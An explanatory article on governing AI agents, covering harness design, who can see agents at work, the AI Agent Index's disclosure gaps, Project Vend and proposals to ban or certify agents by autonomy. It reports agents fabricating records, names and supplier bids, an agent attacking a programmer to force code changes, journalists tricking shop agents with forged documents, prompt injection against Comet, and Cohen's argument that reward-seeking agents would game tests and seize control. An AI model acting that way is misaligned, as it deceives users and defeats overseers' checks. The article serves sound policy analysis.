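# Regulating the design of AI agents and outside inspection of deployed software

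## What an AI agent is made of and who can see it at work

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with limited human supervision. It is built around an AI model, usually a language model of the kind behind chatbots. An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The agent plans a step, carries it out, checks the result, revises the plan and continues until it has finished the task or needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. It reads each photograph, picks out the vendor and the amount, and submits the claim through the employer's expense software. If the software flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly limit, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the company's expense policy before trying again.

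The makers of an agent decide beforehand what it may do, when it must ask for permission and what it records. Outsiders can see little of this once the software is in use. Regulation therefore deals partly with how agents are designed and partly with who may inspect them after deployment.

Agents differ from other AI systems by degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system's "agenticness" as rising with the difficulty of the goals it can reach, the complexity of its surroundings, and its ability to adapt to surprises and work unsupervised. Some proposals for regulation are based on an autonomy level, a grade for how far an agent acts without human approval.

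Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that early in 2026 software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single requests by a model to use an outside program) that customers' systems made through the company's public interface. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few per cent. The number of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, doubled between January and mid-February.

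### The parts and who decides about them

Engineers call the software around the model the scaffold, or the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats it as a separate layer of governance, because it is the model's only means of receiving information, using tools, keeping track of its progress in a task and affecting the world. Four parties make the design choices. The model developer trains the model, and the agent developer builds the scaffold. The deployer, an organisation or a person, puts the agent to use, and the user gives it a task. One company often fills several of these roles.

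The model developer first trains the model, deciding which behaviour to reward. Those who later build on or use the model cannot easily undo the result, although a second firm may train it further for its own purposes. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models in ambiguous situations and rewards them for pausing to ask. The agent developer then usually writes the system instructions, a text that the model receives before any task. A deployer may add rules, such as flagging every expense above a hundred dollars.

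Tools are the programs the agent can operate, such as a web browser, an email account, or a payment system. The agent developer connects them, and in many products the user can switch them off. An agent also needs memory, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and a task that runs for weeks will exceed that limit. Usually, the agent writes notes and reads them back later. The agent developer decides what goes into the notes and whether the agent may rewrite them.

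Permissions determine which files, accounts and systems the agent's tools can reach. Deployers and users mostly control these permissions, and the same agent poses a different risk on a laptop inside a company network than on a private phone. Approval steps determine when the agent must wait for a person. In Claude's apps, a user can set each kind of action to run freely, require approval or be blocked, so the agent could, for example, read a calendar without asking but not send an invitation. Records depend on what the agent developer built the scaffold to store and how long the deployer keeps it.

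Users can change many of these settings, but the developer picks the defaults, which stay in place for anyone who never opens the settings. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action. Anthropic found that even then, newcomers turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a new default in August, under which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In October the company extended the change to most Claude apps on several of its plans. It reports that in its own tests the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The software developer Simon Willison accepts the argument, because people who must click "OK" every few steps stop reading, but he points out that the check would still have failed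 to block the risky action in 11% of cases. Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval to change the default.

Responsibility for an agent's failure is hard to assign when several parties could have prevented it, because each can plausibly blame the others. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model. The company running the agent could have required approval before it bought anything, the user could have not let it make purchases, and even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

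### Project Vend

The best-documented public example of these choices at work is a small shop, made up of a refrigerator and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run it for about a month in the spring of 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the design. The instructions told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its tools let it search the web, change prices at the checkout, talk to customers over the messaging service Slack and send emails, which in reality reached only Andon Labs. It kept notes on balances and expected cash flow. Andon's staff did the physical work for an hourly fee.

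The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes below cost, and for a time it directed payments to an account that did not exist. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic blamed insufficient scaffolding and the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it grant customers' requests too readily.

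In the second phase, the company replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, as it reported in a December sequel also called *Project Vend* (2025). The agent got a customer database, a proper web browser, an inventory list that showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still had no means of paying, so a person had to make every purchase. A second agent, the "CEO", set targets and decided on financial requests, and a third made branded merchandise. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

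It is hard to tell which change improved the shop's results. The models, tools and instructions all changed within a few months, while the staff grew tired of haggling, and no comparison in the report isolates the effect of any one of these. Anthropic gives much of the credit to making the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Under the supervising agent, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the supervising agent, and notes that both agents ran on the same model and so shared its blind spots.

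The agent had a harder time in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where Joanna Stern let it run a machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025. According to her account, which To Vima reprinted, the first week used the older version, on Sonnet 3.7. Close to 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One cited an invented company rule and got the agent to cut every price to zero. The agent also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000. Anthropic then installed the improved version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent, and for a while it refused price cuts. A reporter later produced forged incorporation papers and forged minutes of a board meeting suspending the CEO's powers. Both agents accepted them and made everything free again.

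*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the episode to argue that agents fail in ways the law does not anticipate, and it attributes the $1,000 loss to the improved system. Stern's chronology places the loss under the old one. This correction changes the comparison between the two systems. The new design resisted the tricks that had ruined its predecessor, but was fooled by one that Anthropic's report on its own offices does not mention. Anthropic had brought in the journalists because its own employees had largely stopped trying to fool the agent. A calm month in that office could mean that the agent was sturdier or that the testers were bored, and the sales figures alone could not show which. If the rule that a person places each order also applied at the newspaper, then a person ordered the PlayStation, and the approval step did not prevent the purchase.

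These were 2025 models, and their successors run shops much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a shop simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended the year with about $15,500 on average. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes an Andon agent that about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break before a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, similar to the forgery that had worked at the Journal, but it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases that nobody had made.

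### Who sees what

In the policy literature, visibility means information about who uses agents, where, why and how. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 summary of a longer paper, notes that the company running an agent for its users generally has access to all the agent's inputs and outputs. The model developer may see much less. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but when another firm builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic sees separate requests and cannot reliably join them into one piece of work. When Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million such tool calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% appeared to have a person involved somewhere. The company could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real or simulated, or whether anyone reviewed the results later.

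The table below extends this to six parties. A counterparty is a person, website or firm that an agent deals with on somebody else's behalf.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training and tests; whole sessions in its own products; separate requests from other firms' agents | How other firms' agents combine those requests, and what happens afterwards |
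| Deployer | Inputs, outputs and tool use of agents it runs itself; logs, if it keeps them | How the developer trained the model |
| User | The task, the agent's messages, requests for approval, the result | Steps the agent took without asking |
| Counterparty | The messages, orders or page visits that reach it | Whether an agent sent them, and for whom |
| Regulator | Published documents and whatever firms report or the law obliges them to hand over | Everyday conduct |
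| Researcher | Published documents, results of their own tests, data that a firm chooses to share | Most logs of real use |

Regulators and researchers see the least because they don't normally handle any of the data. A deployer that rents an agent from another company may see no more than a user does. Chan notes that when people run agents on their own hardware, no intermediary company holds the inputs and outputs. The proposed remedy for counterparties is an agent identifier, which shows others that an agent is acting and possibly which agent it is and whom it acts for.

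Monitoring means watching an agent's actions while it is in use, and either people or software can do it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes both. Staff read the shop agents' Slack messages, while other models scanned the rest of the output in short, overlapping sections. Using short sections saved money but often left the scanning models unable to check whether an agent's statement was true. So Andon also reviewed its activity logs, the stored records of inputs, outputs and actions, in much larger sections.

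All of that was a company checking its own system. In a third-party inspection, somebody who neither built nor runs a system examines it or its records. An audit is an inspection against a stated standard that ends in a reported judgment. The Journal's three weeks were closer to an inspection than an audit, since the reporters attacked the agent as they pleased and published the outcome but didn't measure it against a standard. Disclosure requires no inspector because the firm itself hands over the information. Andon published its report by choice, whereas a disclosure duty legally requires a firm to give specified information to users, regulators or the public.

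### Three questions about alignment

Alignment is the degree to which an agent pursues what its developer and user intend, by means they would accept. An outsider judging alignment has to start by checking both the goal and the methods, because an agent can get one right and the other wrong. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished Andon's simulated year with an average of $11,182, a record at the time, but fabricated supplier bids along the way. The balance sheet alone would not have revealed the fabrication. By contrast, the agent running the shop in Anthropic's office was generous to customers but neglected the profit it was supposed to make.

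It also matters whether an agent's behaviour in testing predicts its behaviour in use. One reason for doubt, seen in Project Vend, is that new people try new things. Another is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. An agent can find out how a test is set up. In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent discovered that it was communicating through Slack, although it had been instructed that it was using email. Andon, whose machines all stood in the offices of AI companies and their neighbours, wrote in 2025 that it might move to less hostile settings if models became aware of how unusual their situation was.

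An agent's records may be false, and a note that the agent composes is weaker evidence than a log that the scaffold writes automatically. During the first phase of Project Vend, the agent sent messages promising to deliver goods in person, in a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke, but no such meeting took place. In another of Andon's shops, an agent running on GPT-5 described a purchasing tool that it did not have, down to the input fields.

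An agent's false statement can go unnoticed unless the record includes its reasoning. When one of Andon's founders asked a shop agent who made sure its prices were fair, it replied that a pricing team did and, on request, gave four names. Nothing the customer could see contradicted this, but in its stored reasoning the model had written that it had no actual names and settled on generic ones. Andon Labs asks its reasoning models for a written summary of their thinking to catch such cases, but expects that more capable models could learn to leave their real motives out of it.

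## What developers disclose: the AI Agent Index

Researchers outside an AI company rely mostly on what the company publishes. The AI Agent Index is a public database of that material, with one entry for each agent. A group from MIT, Cambridge, Harvard, Stanford, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and other institutions has produced two editions, which describe agents available at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

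The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 agents, with 33 fields of information for each. Developers were fairly open about their products but much less open about safety. About 70% of the agents had public documentation, and half had public code. But the researchers found a safety policy for only 13 of the 67, results of the developer's own safety tests for five, and tests by outsiders for six.

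### How the researchers chose and described 30 agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) covered fewer agents in more depth. They used the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to find 95 candidate products, then checked each against a list of criteria. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things on a computer, and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be prominent, which meant having heavy search traffic, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had signed certain industry safety commitments. It had to be a public product that worked off the shelf and was not confined to one field. Claude Code qualified because it can do general work by writing code.

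Of the 30 agents that met the index's inclusion criteria, 12 are chat applications with tools, five operate a web browser, and 13 are enterprise platforms that businesses use to build agents for jobs such as sales or customer support.

Each entry has 45 fields in six categories: the product, the company, the technical design, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems and websites, and safety. Seven authors filled in the fields from public documents, demonstrations and papers. They opened accounts where they could, but ran no experiments. Each author handled certain fields for all the agents, so that the same person judged a given question every time, and a second person reviewed the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then searched the web for primary sources on each field and proposed an answer with a confidence rating. A person compared the proposed answer with the original one and checked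 the sources before changing anything.

On 12 December 2025 the team sent every company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. By then 23% had replied in some form, but companies had made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. For the first edition, Casper and colleagues had received replies from 36%. Staufer and colleagues attribute the difference to the academic groups in that edition, which answered more readily. For most of the agents, then, nobody at the company confirmed the entry, and a company's silence is weak evidence that its entry was correct, especially since the review period fell over Christmas.

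### What they found

Of the 30 agents, 24 came out or received major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. Staufer and colleagues graded the agents' autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch. They also counted how many of the eight safety fields in each entry had no public information. Those fields cover guardrails, containment, the risks evaluated, internal tests, third-party tests, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents.

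| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The order of the last two rows could easily change, because there are only five browser agents and a single field moves their figure by two and a half points. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 statement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, presented browser agents as the worst, at 64% against 63% for enterprise agents. Later corrections reversed the order.

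The researchers found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Sixteen had no clear statement about how they treat websites, such as whether they obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. Nine had published scores on capability tests.

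According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents operate at "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. In a case study of ChatGPT Agent, Staufer and colleagues count only two agents with a dedicated system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks), and Codex and Claude Code are not among them. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear under that name among the 30 products on the AI Agent Index website. Even if all four are counted, they make up fewer than a third of the 13 most autonomous agents. The number of agents with third-party tests is also uncertain. The paper documents such tests for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, but the entry for ChatGPT Agent lists SecureBio as an outside tester of biological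 risks.

The share of agents with a published safety policy or framework went from 19% in the first edition to 50% in the second, while the share with documented outside tests went from 9% to 10%. The two editions are not directly comparable, because the second dropped the small academic projects and kept only nine fields unaltered. It also included some agents because their developers had signed safety commitments, which by itself would raise the share with a framework. The result for outside tests is more informative, because the share hardly moved even though the sample had shifted towards large, prominent companies, which could best afford such tests.

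### One entry, field by field

Comet, one of the products in the AI Agent Index, is a web browser with a built-in agent. According to its entry, Perplexity released Comet in July 2025 and advertises it for anything a user might delegate, from sorting an inbox to ordering groceries. Perplexity is a for-profit company incorporated in Delaware. It has published terms of service and an acceptable use policy, and says it complies with standards for data security, privacy and card payments, but the Index's researchers found no AI safety or trust framework.

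The Index lists the agent's model as "unsure", so a reader can't tell which model's safety documents to consult. The agent takes in web pages and the user's requests, and acts in the browser. It has a memory, but Perplexity gives few details of how this works, and the code is closed.

The AI Agent Index puts Comet's autonomy at level 4 or 5. The researchers could not decide between the two because they had never seen Comet ask for approval. The Index therefore lists Comet's approval requirements as "Not applicable" and states that Comet carries on by itself once a user has started it. That conclusion is based on limited use. Comet might ask before some kinds of purchase that the researchers did not encounter, and a few deliberate experiments would have settled the question. They did see a sidebar listing the agent's actions and a way to stop it at any time.

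The identification fields are nearly empty. The researchers found no statement on whether the agent tells people it is an AI, and no documented technical marker that identifies it to websites. Third parties reported that it looked like an ordinary Chrome browser.

In the safety fields, Perplexity describes defences against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants text on a web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction. The entry lists prompt injection as a risk the company evaluated, but has "None found" for the results, as it does for third-party tests, benchmark scores and containment. Perplexity has a reward scheme for people who report bugs. The last field, on incidents, is the most specific, and lists a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer and a successful prompt injection by Brave, which makes a rival browser. An outsider can learn from the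 attackers that attacks on Comet have worked, but not how often they work or whether Perplexity has measured this.

The AI Agent Index's entry on *ChatGPT Agent* is much fuller but still has gaps. It cites a dedicated system card and names the datasets behind many of the agent's tests. But the field for compliance standards reads "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT", and the researchers again assumed that the agent resembles ChatGPT in how it treats websites. The Index's ChatGPT entry records OpenAI's position that robots.txt "may not apply" to visits that a user requests. Users request nearly everything the agent does, so readers cannot tell whether it follows robots.txt at all.

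### What silence means

Staufer and colleagues distinguish "None", a confirmed absence, from "None found", which means only that they found no public information. In the second case, the developer may have run no test, run one without publishing the results, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two the team covered.

There is good evidence that firms know more than they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual exercise that scores the makers of large AI models on 100 indicators of openness. In 2023 the organisers used only public information. In 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports, and every company assessed in both years disclosed new information, on 16.6 indicators on average. Several disclosed how much computing power they had used to train their models, which they almost certainly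 knew already. Others explained that they employed no human labour to create training data, which they had not disclosed before.

Developers can also stop disclosing information they once published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. The average score fell from 58 to 40 that year, but the organisers had rewritten many indicators, which may explain part of the fall.

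Although this evidence concerns models, it also shows why nobody can conclude from the index that 25 agent developers skipped safety testing. The absence of published results does provide some information, since a company with a flattering result has a reason to publish it, and nine of the agents came with capability scores. But a company might also withhold a good safety result because it would first have to explain the risk. Whether a developer skipped testing or just did not publish the results matters little to a customer choosing a product today, because an unpublished test does not help them judge it.

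### Why a model's documents do not describe the agent

When developers do publish safety evidence, much of it concerns the underlying language model. Staufer objects in the University of Cambridge statement that critical behaviour emerges from "the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself". A model may reliably refuse harmful requests when tested in a chat window. That test does not cover how the model behaves with a browser logged in to the user's email, where a stranger's web page can supply the harmful request and the agent can carry it out.

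The gap between what was tested and what people use can be wide even for a well-documented product such as Claude Code. Staufer and colleagues chose it as their sample entry because its documentation was so full, and it was the only agent for which they found information in all eight safety fields. However, the fields for internal and third-party tests cite the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, a model. Some of those tests involved tools, which brings them closer to real use. But a Claude Code user can pick any Claude model, and the agent's autonomy ranges from level 1 in planning mode to level 4 with automatic approval. The cited results may not cover the combination that results from changing the model or the autonomy level. The entry also describes Claude Code as asking before it edits files or runs commands, a default that Anthropic replaced in August 2026.

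Evidence about an agent on an enterprise platform is split between companies. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business build agents from templates, and these run on OpenAI models that the platform selects. OpenAI can document the model and HubSpot can document the platform, but the customer decides what triggers the agent and whether it must wait for approval. HubSpot reports that a security firm tried to break into Breeze, but does not disclose the method or the results.

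*AGENT-O* (2026), a proposal for standard records on healthcare agents, identifies a related problem in research papers. The papers usually explained how researchers evaluated an agent more fully than how they configured it, when a human reviewed its work, or what happened if it failed, so readers get a score without a full description of the system tested.

Model documents are still useful. Almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a weakness in one model may affect many products. A good result for a model is much less informative about those products, because each agent's developer can introduce new weaknesses.

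### What a disclosure duty could add

Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already regulate the makers of models. A disclosure duty based on the index's fields would require the developer of each agent to describe its tools, approval steps, monitoring and tests. The main benefit would be replacing "None found" entries with answers. Developers would have to identify any safety tests they had run or state that they had run none.

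Some of the demand for disclosure comes from businesses. Practitioners who took part in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted every agent to carry a card, like a nutrition label, listing its tools, its autonomy level and evidence of "least privilege", meaning that it can reach only the data and tools its task requires. The index covers tools and autonomy but has no separate field for least privilege, and it would be sensible to add one. One of the leaders of the index's first edition suggested in AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) that governance institutions could maintain their own index. Backed by a legal duty, such an institution could also demand an update whenever a default changed, whereas the academic index describes agents as they were on a single day, 31 December.

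An outsider with an ordinary account could check some of the answers, such as whether the agent pauses at a checkout or stops on command. Checking others, such as the results of internal tests, would require access to the company's records. A cryptographic signature would not remove the need for these checks. Six of the 30 agents support Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents find one another using machine-readable cards that providers can sign. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that the signature helps to establish who issued the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true.

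Casper and colleagues declined to rank developers partly because a ranking could encourage perfunctory, selective disclosure. A statutory form carries the same risk, since a developer could write "we conduct regular red-teaming" without telling readers anything useful. The form would need to require developers to state which version of the agent the testers used, with which tools and permissions, and what went wrong. Even a complete answer might describe an unsuitable test. Staufer says in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) that evaluations should fit the context in which people use an agent, but that this is very hard and only the very big AI companies currently do it. A smaller firm required to report might run a cheap generic test just to have something to report.

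A developer's form also doesn't show who is running a particular agent. The same article describes the case of Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who reported in February 2026 that an agent had published an attack on him to make him accept its changes to an open-source project. An anonymous person later claimed to own the agent and to have given it only general instructions. In October a volunteer writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents' activity on the public internet, described what looked like an agent searching five archives of historical newspapers. The volunteer could not identify the model or the operator.

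## Proposals to ban some agents and grade the rest by autonomy

A disclosure duty lets developers build any agent, provided they describe it. Some researchers want governments to ban certain agents. Others would let developers decide how independently an agent works, but have an outside body certify the decision.

### The argument for a ban

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in the journal Science, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) called for a ban on what they term long-term planning agents. In September 2024, Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained on a Center for AI Policy podcast that the term covers any algorithm designed to make plans and choose the one it expects to best advance a given goal over a long period.

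The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts its behaviour to get more. If such an agent has learned to maximise its total reward over many years, people who control the reward can still reduce it or switch the agent off. A plan that takes this power away from them would therefore be expected to bring more reward than one that leaves it in place, as long as it is likely to succeed. The agent needs to understand how its reward reaches it, consider interfering with that process, and have some means of doing so, but it doesn't need to dislike people. Once it controlled the reward, it would still gain from making an interruption less likely, and because that probability never reaches zero, it could always use more energy to reduce it further. Cohen considers human extinction a likely side effect.

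According to this view, testing offers little protection. Observing an agent that has no opportunity to escape control does not show what it would do with one, and giving a capable agent a real opportunity is too dangerous. Testers could stage a fake opportunity, but an agent that recognised the test would have a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen expects that researchers could spend years showing that staged tests work, but that all their results would come from agents unable to recognise the tests.

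Cohen and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They would relax the rule if researchers learned how to make such agents safely.

### How the premises fit the agents of 2026

In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as a hybrid that owed its strength mainly to imitating human text, with some fairly weak reinforcement learning on top. Cohen considers imitation much safer, because a perfect imitation of a person does only what a person would do. Since 2024 developers have come to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, especially for models that reason at length before they act, so the article's premise about training fits today's agents better than those of 2024. In a March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) warned that AI companies may be heading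 towards the kind of agent the article describes.

Long planning horizons are harder to find in practice. Developers generally reward an agent for completing a task, and an agent that pursues only that reward gains little from controlling what people do afterwards. Cohen has himself proposed limiting agents' horizons in this way as a safeguard. The protection weakens as tasks get longer, because an agent rewarded for a year's profit would have time to benefit from getting rid of its supervisors.

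The argument's weakest step is from being trained on reward to wanting reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, which could be a habit of doing the job properly. If it works, Anthropic's practice of rewarding its models for pausing to ask trains them to defer to people. In the shop experiments, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while making a record profit, as one would expect if the argument were right, but the earlier model in Anthropic's office gave its profits away. Neither result shows an agent resisting control.

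*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites press coverage of a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked another company's platform, so breaking out of human constraints is no longer hypothetical. Holding on to power against determined opposition would take much more ability, and agents were still making simple mistakes that year. The agent that served Fortune's journalists, for example, lost track of several snack orders.

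The premise about testing has gained the most support, because current models often recognise that they are being tested. Tests still catch some misconduct, such as Opus 5's fabricated bids. But when a model may have recognised a test, passing it is weak evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

### Definition, cost and enforcement

A law would have to identify the forbidden agents before anyone built them. Taken literally, the definition of a long-term planning agent could include a program that schedules a shipping company's fleet for the next decade. Cohen accepts that some such agents would be harmless or even magnificent, but replies that nobody yet knows how to build those reliably. The ban would therefore depend on the words "sufficiently capable". Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources in training that it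 might have dangerous abilities.

The obvious measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of adjustable parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. On the podcast, Cohen mentioned exponents in the twenties and in the thirties but did not commit to a figure, and thresholds within that range could differ by a factor of billions.

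Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that limits on training miss the computation agents do while they run, which now gives them much of their ability. Osogami proposes instead to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. If experience shows that sequences of a certain length carry very little risk, regulators could allow sequences one step longer, and so on. The advantage is that an agent's actions are easy to count, whereas the state of the world it acts in is hard to observe. However, the proposal assumes that each single action is harmless because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones. A programming agent can write a script and run it with a single command that may delete a thousand files. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would instead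 measure an agent's agency directly and control it separately from intelligence.

The ban would also stop some useful agents. Cohen concedes this and would exempt systems trained below the threshold and those that purely imitate people. Better research could narrow the ban, but Cohen thinks it is too risky for governments to wait for it. Whether losing those useful agents is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks a takeover is, so people who doubt that training on reward produces an agent bent on reward will see little reason to accept the loss.

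According to the abstract of the article by Cohen and colleagues, domestic enforcement would involve mandatory reporting and controls on production. Abroad, Cohen suggests either restricting other countries' access to the necessary resources or signing treaties with verification. Both are difficult, and a fixed threshold would weaken over time as developers learned to build equally capable agents with less computation. Companies also have little reason to comply voluntarily. The technical remedies that Cohen listed in the March talk, including imitation and short-sightedness, all appear to make a system less capable, so a company that adopted them when its competitors did not would fall behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would halt progress towards superintelligence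 by treaty but keep current applications available. That would reduce the immediate disruption but would not solve the problem of verification.

### Agents that write their own code

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) judge which agents should not be built by what an agent can do to its own software. All four worked at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They rank systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses between two paths, then picks a tool, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

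They collected descriptions of agents from product pages, surveys, news reports and research, sorted the claims under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each would change with greater autonomy. They judged that several benefits would grow, including assistance and efficiency, but so would risks to safety, security and privacy, because people would have fewer opportunities to step in. They found no clear benefit that required full autonomy. They relied on reasoning and ran no experiments, so they could identify ways autonomy might cause harm but not how often it would.

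Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. The case strongly supports a human check before a catastrophic and irreversible action, but it is weaker evidence for restricting low-stakes agents, such as one that reformats spreadsheets. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities, if anyone builds it. This is their reply to those who want such a system and expect it to be fully autonomous.

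Programming agents such as Claude Code already write and run code all day, which puts them at the top of the ranking by control. A ban based on that ranking would outlaw the most widely used kind of agent. But Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly in their text, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, an agent confined to one folder on one computer would remain semi-autonomous, and whether the ban covered an agent would depend on how tight its constraints are and whether they hold.

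### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on five levels, according to the role each agent leaves to its user. The AI Agent Index used the same levels. To explain them, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent whose model, tools and computer are fixed. The user asks it for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States.

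| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
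| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers the report alone; the user can read its log or shut it down |

The model is equally capable in every row and only the design differs, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice developers make rather than a by-product of progress. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as an agent's capacity to act on an intention, limited in practice by its tools. A program that has only a calculator but runs unattended all day has more autonomy and less agency than one that has a browser and an email account but asks before acting.

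With this distinction, regulators could require a capable model's developer to keep a person involved instead of banning the model. But the person's involvement has to be real. Feng and colleagues worry that users may approve requests without reading them, and that misaligned agents may exploit this to get permission for risky actions. They also point out that a level-4 agent that can make money after one click of approval may be about as risky as a level-5 agent that needs no click.

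Different scales use the same words and numbers in different ways. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, includes a scale in which the AI is the consultant at level 2. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3. The survey also states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while the AI Agent Index placed browser agents at levels 4 to 5. A law that referred to "level 3" would therefore have to specify the scale. The car industry avoided some of this confusion by agreeing on common levels of driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for businesses that build their own agents, cites those levels as a precedent and adopts Feng and colleagues' scale.

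### What a certificate would establish

Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, instructions, tools and environment. A government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company could issue it. The developer would supply a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, perhaps by a faster route if the change was small.

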